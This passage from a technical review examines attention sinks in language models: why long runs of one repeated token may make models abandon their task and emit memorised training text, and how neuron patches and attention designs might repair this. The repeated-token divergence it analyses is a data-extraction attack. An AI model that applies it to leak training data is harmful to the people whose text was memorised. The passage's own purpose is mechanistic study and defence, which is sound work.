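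This is the right kind of experiment because it changes the suspected cause and looks at the output, but two examples cannot establish how often the patch works. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and even a small change to their calculations can alter the text that follows. Yona and colleagues did not compare their patch with a similar change to other neurons. For their ablations in four models, they measured the norms of hidden states, not whether the models stayed on task.

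Yona and colleagues' evidence on memorised text is a single case. They used Pythia-12B because its training data, unlike Llama's, is public. After 50 copies of a common word, the model wrote a short explanation of 3D printing that described making a digital model and slicing it into layers. A web page in the training data explains the same steps in different words, and the researchers call the output a rephrasing of that page.

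A paraphrase is weak evidence of memorisation. Many web pages describe 3D printing in these terms, and a model trained on several of them could write this passage without storing any one of them. In the main memorisation test in *Gemini 2.5*, Google counted a 50-token continuation as memorised only if it matched the source exactly or within an edit distance of 10%. By that standard, the Pythia passage would not count as memorised from the page.

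It is also unclear whether sink neurons were active in this case. Pythia-12B is not one of the four models in which Yona and colleagues identified such neurons, and those models needed 450 to 4,000 copies to form sinks. Fifty copies might still be enough in Pythia-12B, since results for the much smaller Pythia-1B suggest that a different token at the start loses its influence after a few dozen copies. Any copies the model writes itself also lengthen the run. Recording the norm of each copy would show whether sinks had formed before the model changed the subject.

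Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how attention sinks lead to leaked training data. They did not measure a success rate for their sequences of different tokens that share a first-layer head, because it is hard to tell whether an output comes from the training data.

### How sinks could stop a model repeating

Active sink neurons could plausibly cause divergence, although the evidence is indirect. To repeat a word, a model needs information about that word at the last copy, where it predicts the next token. Once the copies become sinks, their massive activations crowd out most of that information and their value vectors shrink, so a head that attends to them retrieves little about the word.

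The instruction to repeat the word could also lose its influence, because a large group of sinks leaves almost no attention for ordinary tokens, including those of the instruction.

The convergence theorem implies that the model's prediction also approaches the one it would make given the word alone. Many different tokens can follow a single word at the start of a text, so the model should become less certain, which fits the result for Llama-2-70B. The model may then write as if beginning a new document. This would explain why it produces fluent, unrelated text, but not why some of that text is memorised.

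However, the theorem does not depend on sink neurons, so a long enough run of repeated tokens could make the instruction's effect negligible even if those neurons stayed inactive. Patching them might therefore only delay divergence.

### Other causes of trouble with repetition

Some failures on repeated input may not involve sink neurons. Representational collapse, for example, should make a model miscount copies or stop at the wrong point, because it can no longer distinguish runs of nearly equal length. Collapse does not explain a change of subject, because if another copy is the most likely next token, it should remain so while the hidden state hardly changes.

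Copying can also become too strong. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. When the input repeats one token, the copied token is nearly always that same token. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually wrote too many copies, and the excess grew sharply as the requested number increased. With rare tokens, they often stopped too early.

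The researchers identified the induction heads by measuring how much each head helped a model complete a copying task and selecting the top 2%. As Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating, these heads accounted for a sharply rising share of all the heads' influence, and the model became more certain of its next token. The heads' share stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. Continued repetition is the opposite of divergence, in which the model stops repeating.

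They then weakened the induction heads more as the text grew longer. They report that Qwen2.5-7B could then follow requests for up to 512 copies, but their comparison of methods lists only 118.9 copies for a request of 512. The change clearly reduced repetition, but the model may have stopped too soon instead of counting correctly.

A LessWrong post on ablating induction heads reports the opposite effect in two sizes of GPT-2, where removing the heads increased local repetition. Both results could be right, since GPT-2 is much older and wasn't trained to follow instructions. Together, they count against the idea that induction heads always make a model more repetitive.

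Some MLP neurons also promote repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over 30 tokens on either side of the point where the repetition began:

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

The neurons with the largest increases were most common in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. Zeroing them reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, while zeroing random neurons had less effect. Raising the activations of repetition neurons caused many new loops, but raising those of random neurons also caused quite a few, which is why the comparison with random neurons is necessary.

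Unlike these, sink neurons are in early layers and respond to the BOS token before anything has repeated.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studied both components in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to recognise patterns in letters or words after seeing ten examples. Removing three or more induction heads reduced its recall of the letter patterns by about 76%, and removing repetition neurons in the last layers reduced recall by up to 60%. Removing both nearly eliminated its ability to recognise patterns. Removing repetition neurons only in the middle layers harmed performance much less and still made generated text less repetitive. Many of the components that cause repetition therefore also seem to help the model learn from examples.

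Two other papers looked for the causes of repetition in features, which are patterns of activity rather than single neurons: *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In Qwen3-8B, the activation of certain features rose sharply when an endless loop began and stayed high. Suppressing these features reduced repetition, and amplifying them caused it in previously normal text.

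Identical loops can have different causes, so the output alone cannot identify the mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made Pythia-1.4B write the same repeated phrases in two settings. In the first, the model fell into a loop while continuing ordinary text, and its confidence was high from the start. In the second, the input already contained the phrase twice, and the model's confidence rose more gradually. One head in layer 8 strongly supported the loop after ordinary text but worked against it when the input contained the repeated phrase.

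Researchers also disagree about whether these loops come from repetition in the training data or from circuits in the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that no broad study has compared independently trained models using one measure. The two explanations overlap, because repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form.

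### When the effect depends on where the answer is read

Repeating a noun can raise or lower the probability that a model predicts it again, depending on where the prediction is made. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tested 13 open models with up to 30 copies of a noun and measured the probability that the noun would come next. In the three models tested immediately after the repeated block, the probability rose and then levelled off as the number of copies increased. When the start of a new sentence came between the block and the prediction, the probability typically rose and then fell.

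For each word, Wang calculated the fall from the highest probability:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{P_{\text{peak}} - P_{30}}{P_{\text{peak}}}$$

The average drop ranged from 14% in SmolLM2-1.7B to 73% in Qwen2.5-14B. The drop is measured from the highest of six values, including the one at 30 copies, so it can never be negative. All 13 averages were clearly above zero, but this is therefore limited evidence of a decline. The average probability curves are more informative, and they began to fall before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability was 22.3% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

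In four of the models, Wang also replaced the block with random words, words of related meaning or 30 copies of an unrelated word. Each replacement made the target noun much less likely. This shows that the noun's probability depends on exact copies, but not that extra copies cause the later fall. The replacement blocks contained no copies of the target, so its probability was low from the start. A block with three copies and 27 filler words would separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

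Attention sinks are one possible explanation. In three models with causal masks, the position where the model made its prediction gave more total attention to the block as the number of copies grew. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total rose from 11% with three copies to 47% with 30, while the average for each copy fell from about 3.7% to 1.6%. A group of sinks would share attention like this, but some of the increase is unavoidable because a longer block makes up more of the text. Wang does not claim that the mechanism is the same, and describes the attention measurements as correlational.

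The drop also appears in ModernBERT, which has no causal mask, so the circuit that marks the first token in Llama-2 cannot explain every case. But it could contribute in Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models add no BOS token and the block comes at the start of the text, so even a few copies should develop massive activations if they are all the same token. The first copy may be a different token, because some tokenisers encode a word differently when no space comes before it. Measuring massive activations across the block would show whether the copies develop them.

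### What a proper test needs

A proper test would measure how often a model leaves its task across many tokens, run lengths and random seeds. Chance alone can end a repetition. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a different token at each step. The probability that it has done so within $n$ steps is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If a model has a constant 0.1% chance of leaving the task at each step, the chance that it has left is 63% after 1,000 steps and 95% after 3,000, although nothing inside the model has changed. If sink neurons cause the divergence, the chance at each step should instead rise when the repeated tokens become attention sinks.

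The existing measurements lead to two more predictions. Llama-1 should begin to diverge after far fewer copies than Llama-3, because it needs far fewer to form sinks. In Llama-2-7B, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" should cause less divergence than repeating other tokens, because these three did not become sinks.

Researchers would also need to test the effects of both lowering and raising the sink neurons' activations. Holding the activations at ordinary values on the repeated tokens, but not on the BOS token, should keep the model on task during a long run of repeats. Raising them during a short run should make the model diverge. One control would make the same change to an equal number of random neurons in the same layer. Ordinary neurons write much less to the residual stream, so a second control should match the size of the change to the stream as well as the number of neurons.

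*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) is a useful model for this design. Its experiments on Google's Gemma 4 models keep the choice of edits separate from the final evaluation, which uses new texts and matched controls. In one model, the layers that mattered most in ablations were not the best layers to edit, so a successful repair does not prove that researchers have found the original cause.

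The table shows how to distinguish sink neurons from the other possible causes.

| Possible cause | Expected output | What to measure | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sink neurons | The model leaves its task once the run is long enough | Sink neuron activations on later copies | Hold the activations at ordinary values; divergence should become rarer |
| Indistinguishable hidden states | Wrong counts | Difference between the final hidden states at neighbouring lengths | Hold the sink neurons at ordinary values; the wrong counts should remain |
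| Overactive induction heads | Too many copies | Their share of all heads' influence on the next token | Weaken them, then weaken the same number of other heads |
| Repetition neurons | Loops in ordinary text | Activations before and after a loop begins | Zero them, then zero the same number of random neurons |

To show that repeated input makes memorised text more likely, researchers would also have to use a model with public training data and compare its output after divergence with its output without repeated input. Without that comparison, a low rate of memorised text, such as 0.2%, cannot show that repetition increased it.

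## Repairing the circuit and checking the repair

Zeroing neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B shrinks the massive activations on repeated tokens, but it also shrinks those on the first token, which the model needs. Yona and colleagues therefore wrote a patch that limits the neuron only after the first position. The patch hardly changes scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they did not measure how often it keeps a model on task. It will probably fail on some inputs. Other researchers have weakened the sink by changing the attention mechanism, usually before training, but very few have tested these designs on long runs of one token.

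### How the patch works

For token $i$, the neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from each set of input weights:

$$A_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x_i, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}} \cdot x_i$$

The patch changes only $u_i$:

1. While the model reads the input, the patch stores $u_2$, the value at the second token.
2. It writes $u_2$ in place of $u_i$ at every later position and leaves $u_1$ alone.
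3. While the model generates text one token at a time, the patch writes the stored $u_2$ at each new token.

From the second token onwards, the activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_2$. Yona and colleagues treat $u_2$ as a "no-sink" value because the second token of an ordinary text does not activate the neuron strongly.

Suppose $g$ and $u$ are 30 and 40 on the first token but 0.3 and 0.4 on the second. A late copy that closely resembles a first token would normally have an activation of about 1,200. The patch lowers $u$ to 0.4 but leaves $g$ at 30, so the activation becomes $30 \times 0.4 = 12$. That is 100 times smaller, but still well above the second token's activation of about 0.07.

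The patch leaves the true sink intact because the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later tokens. Changes at later positions therefore can't affect the first token, which keeps the same massive activations and the same key in every layer. If the patch also stops the copies from becoming sinks, they no longer draw attention away from the first token.

### What the benchmarks show

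Yona and colleagues tested three models with and without the patch on five standard benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), HellaSwag (everyday situations), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) and ARC (school science).

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 29.81 → 29.93 (+0.12) | 56.97 → 56.95 (−0.02) | 31.21 → 29.38 (−1.83) | 69.93 → 69.93 (0.00) | 41.89 → 42.15 (+0.26) |
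| Llama-2 7B | 41.20 → 42.17 (+0.97) | 57.12 → 57.13 (+0.01) | 34.15 → 34.39 (+0.24) | 68.98 → 69.06 (+0.08) | 43.52 → 43.34 (−0.18) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 53.41 → 52.58 (−0.83) | 56.23 → 55.75 (−0.48) | 53.37 → 52.26 (−1.11) | 69.30 → 68.82 (−0.48) | 50.17 → 49.66 (−0.51) |

The paper calls these changes negligible but gives no margins of error. Most are small. On a test with 1,000 questions, a loss of 0.48 percentage points would mean about five fewer correct answers.

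Mistral's results are less reassuring, because its score fell on all five tests, by 0.68 points on average. If rises and falls were equally likely, a given model would score lower on all five tests about 3% of the time, and at least one of three models would do so about 9% of the time. The drops could therefore be due to chance, but the patch may also slightly lower Mistral's scores.

These tests cannot show whether the patch works on repeated input, because their questions are ordinary text. The sink neuron is nearly inactive on most of that text, so even a patch that did nothing would pass. The evidence that the patch keeps a model on task still comes from the pair of before-and-after outputs from Llama-1.

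### How the patch can fail

The patch works only if the second token is ordinary. Gu and colleagues proved that when the input is one repeated token with no BOS token, all the copies have identical hidden states, so $u_2$ equals $u_1$ and every later $u_i$. The patch would then replace each value with an identical one, and every copy would keep its massive activations. This is an inference from the proof, not a published test result.

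The same problem could affect a text that merely begins with the same token twice. Without a BOS token, the second token would match the first, and the patch would copy a sink-like value to the whole text. A BOS token prevents this, but a line break right after it might still cause problems, because the first line break in a text can become a sink in Llama-2-7B.

The published code also restarts its position count with each pass through the model. If software feeds in a long prompt in several pieces, the second token of the latest piece becomes the reference, and that token could be deep inside a run of repeated tokens.

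Even with a good reference value, the patch may not shrink the activations enough. RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so a copy can still look like a sink when its massive activation is much smaller than usual. For example, suppose a hidden state has one massive activation of 2,600 and the rest of it has a norm of 13. Dividing the massive activation by 100 would leave 26, which would still account for 80% of the squared length. The patch would have to divide it by about 1,000 to reduce that share to 4%.

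This matters because the patch for Llama-2-7B edits only one of the model's two sink neurons, so the other, neuron 10411, can still respond to the copies. It may contribute little, since the known critical weights into coordinates 1415 and 2533 both come from neuron 7890, but even that could be enough.

The patch also does not correct the confusion in the first attention layer, which still gives late copies nearly the same output as a first token. The instruction before the run still loses influence as the run grows. Because the patch treats the first position differently from the rest, the copies no longer approach the hidden state of a lone token. They should instead approach another fixed state that contains equally little about the instruction. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their patch does not fully remove the weakness of causally masked models on repeated tokens.

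The patch may also affect ordinary text. If neuron 7890 enlarges the hidden state at the first full stop or line break, the patch should suppress the sink there too. The benchmark scores suggest that losing this sink doesn't hurt Llama-2-7B on short questions, but it may on long documents.

The table lists the checks that these possible failures call for.

| What to check | Input | Result if the patch works |
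|---|---|---|
| Whether copies still act as sinks | Up to about 4,000 copies after a BOS token | Ordinary norms after layer 1, and no excess attention to the copies from layer 2 onwards |
| Whether the start of the text matters | The same runs with no BOS token, or with a line break as the second token | The same norms and attention |
| Whether the model can still use its instructions | A question before or after the run | Answers as accurate as with ordinary text of the same length |
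| Whether long ordinary text suffers | Books, code and tables | Unchanged perplexity, including after the first full stop |

### Replacing the sink with a gate

Repairs to a model's design usually aim to remove all attention sinks, including the one on the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* divides these repairs into those that give heads an explicit substitute for the sink and those that remove the conditions that cause it to form.

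An explicit gate can act as a substitute because the sink already works like one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show this by setting the first token's value vector to zero and rewriting the head's output:

$$o_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\; W_O \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

The fractions sum to one, so they describe how the head divides its attention among the other tokens. The factor $1-a_{i1}$ scales the output, so a head that gives the sink 90% of its attention writes at a tenth of full strength.

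If several tokens act as sinks, Fu and colleagues subtract the attention to all of them from 1. Their formula suggests one way a long run of repeated tokens could disrupt a model. If 1,000 enlarged copies receive 99.9% of the attention, the factor falls to 0.001, and the head adds almost nothing even if there is useful information to copy.

Gated attention adds a separate factor that the model calculates from the current token:

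$$o_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\; W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, so the head can reduce its output without sending attention to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* introduced this design, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in 7-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch.

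| Gate | Perplexity | Sink score | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One for each channel, from the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One for each head, from the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One shared by all heads, from the current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One for each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
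| From the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The gate removes most of the sink only if it responds to the current hidden state and can differ between heads. A gate shared across heads removes most of the massive activation but much less of the sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite the same pattern in the original work. There, separate gates reduced first-token attention to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94, but a shared gate left 30.1% of attention on the first token.

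A model described as having "no attention sink" can still have some excess attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, attention spread evenly would give the first token only 0.75% on average. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduces attention to the strongest sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but largely leaves its location unchanged. An inserted end-of-text marker usually became the strongest sink, with or without gating.

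Li and colleagues offer a possible reason for the effect. In layer 1 of a gated model, the average gate value was higher for later tokens. Averaging shrinks the outputs of later tokens, but the higher gate values offset this, so the first token no longer stood out.

Gates seem to work much better when a model has them from the start. Shi and colleagues added them to two existing models during fine-tuning, and both models had lower average scores on five benchmarks than with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B scored 69.8 instead of 73.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 71.4 instead of 77.8. Shi and colleagues suggest that adding the gates late disrupted what the models had already learned.

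### Adding a learned sink to the softmax

GPT-OSS gives each head a learned number $b$, which adds a term to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score. The extra term has no value vector, so attention assigned to it adds nothing to the output. A head can therefore assign unneeded attention to this term instead of to a real token.

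Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with ordinary attention, learned sinks or gates. Compared with ordinary attention, learned sinks raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and gates by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These small gains suggest that models do not need the first token as a sink.

A learned sink does not always displace the first token. Fu and colleagues report that in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, the first token can still receive substantial attention despite the extra parameter. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink took most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained dominant in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design, partly for this reason and partly because it added parameters and complexity.

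The formula allows both sinks to coexist. In the earlier example, a first token with a score of 5 receives 60% of the attention when 100 other tokens score 0. If the head also has a learned sink with $b = 5$, the first token still receives 37%, which is above the usual threshold for a sink.

These cases fit a warning in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. If researchers remove one mechanism for forming the sink before training, the model may learn another. In a trained model, a repair will work only if it targets a component that the model uses. A patch for neuron 7890, for example, doesn't show which neuron to edit in another model.

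### Normalising the output of each head

Head-wise RMSNorm, the normalisation that Li and colleagues used to test their variance account, aims to stop the sink from forming. It rescales each head's averaged values before $W_O$:

$$\bar v_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \hat v_i = \gamma \odot \frac{\bar v_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(\bar v_i)}$$

RMS is the root mean square of the coordinates, and all heads in a layer share the learned scale factors $\gamma$. Averaging can no longer make a later token's output smaller than the first token's.

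In Li and colleagues' 152-million-parameter models, validation loss fell from 2.781 to 2.742, which lowers perplexity by about 4%. This drop is several times the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.01. The hidden states also spread over more directions, with their effective rank rising from 344 to 446.

Li and colleagues compared head-wise RMSNorm with sigmoid attention, which calculates each attention weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. Sigmoid attention also weakened the sink, but the model learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than the standard model. Head-wise RMSNorm therefore looks better on ordinary text, although they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

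### Masking coordinates of the first token

Shi and colleagues weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B with WeMask, their method for changing an existing model without retraining. WeMask zeroes the coordinates of the first token's attention input that have the largest RMSNorm scale factors. With 10% of coordinates masked, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score across five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9.

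The model's accuracy depends on which coordinates are masked. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the unmasked model scored 80%. Masking random coordinates reduced this to 56%, and masking those with the largest activations reduced it to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

Measurements from Llama-2-7B may explain why WeMask does less damage. In layer 2, coordinate 2533 of the first token is about 1.26 after RMSNorm. Before the learned scaling, it should be close to its maximum of 64, so its scale factor must be about 0.02. A method that selects coordinates with large scale factors would skip this one. If Qwen3-4B is similar, WeMask mostly avoids the massive activations that the sink depends on.

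The benefit is also less consistent than the Qwen3-4B result suggests. When Shi and colleagues applied WeMask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without further training, all five scores fell by 0.07 to 0.80 points.

### What these designs would do with a run of one token

No published work appears to test gated attention, head-wise RMSNorm or WeMask on long runs of one token. For learned sinks, *Attention Needs to Focus* reports the nearest result, which is that GPT-OSS keeps its first-position sink on repeated tokens. That result does not show whether the model stays on task after thousands of copies.

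The formulas at least show which designs could tell the copies apart. The table gives one head's output in layer 0 for the $t$-th copy, assuming that the input is a uniform run with nothing before it, every attention score is $s$, and RoPE has no effect.

| Design | Output for the $t$-th copy | Does it change along the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | $W_O v$ | No |
| Gated attention | $\sigma(w \cdot x)\,W_O v$ | No |
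| Head-wise RMSNorm | $W_O\,(\gamma \odot v/\mathrm{RMS}(v))$ | No |
| Learned sink | $\dfrac{t\,e^s}{t\,e^s+e^b}\,W_O v$ | Yes, but less and less |
| Sigmoid attention | $t\,\sigma(s)\,W_O v$ | Yes, at every length |

Gates and head-wise RMSNorm would still leave every copy identical to a first token, but they could make the confusion less harmful because a first token's massive activations are much smaller in these models. Sigmoid attention separates the copies most clearly, but its output grows with the length of the text, which Li and colleagues warn can make training unstable.

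A gate also cannot restore the share of attention that an instruction placed before the run has lost to the copies, because the gate multiplies the head's whole output. It could help only indirectly, by preventing the copies from becoming strong sinks.

WeMask seems the least suitable for this problem. It changes only the first token, so later copies would keep their massive activations while the true sink became weaker. A version for repeated input would have to find the copies with massive activations and mask those instead.
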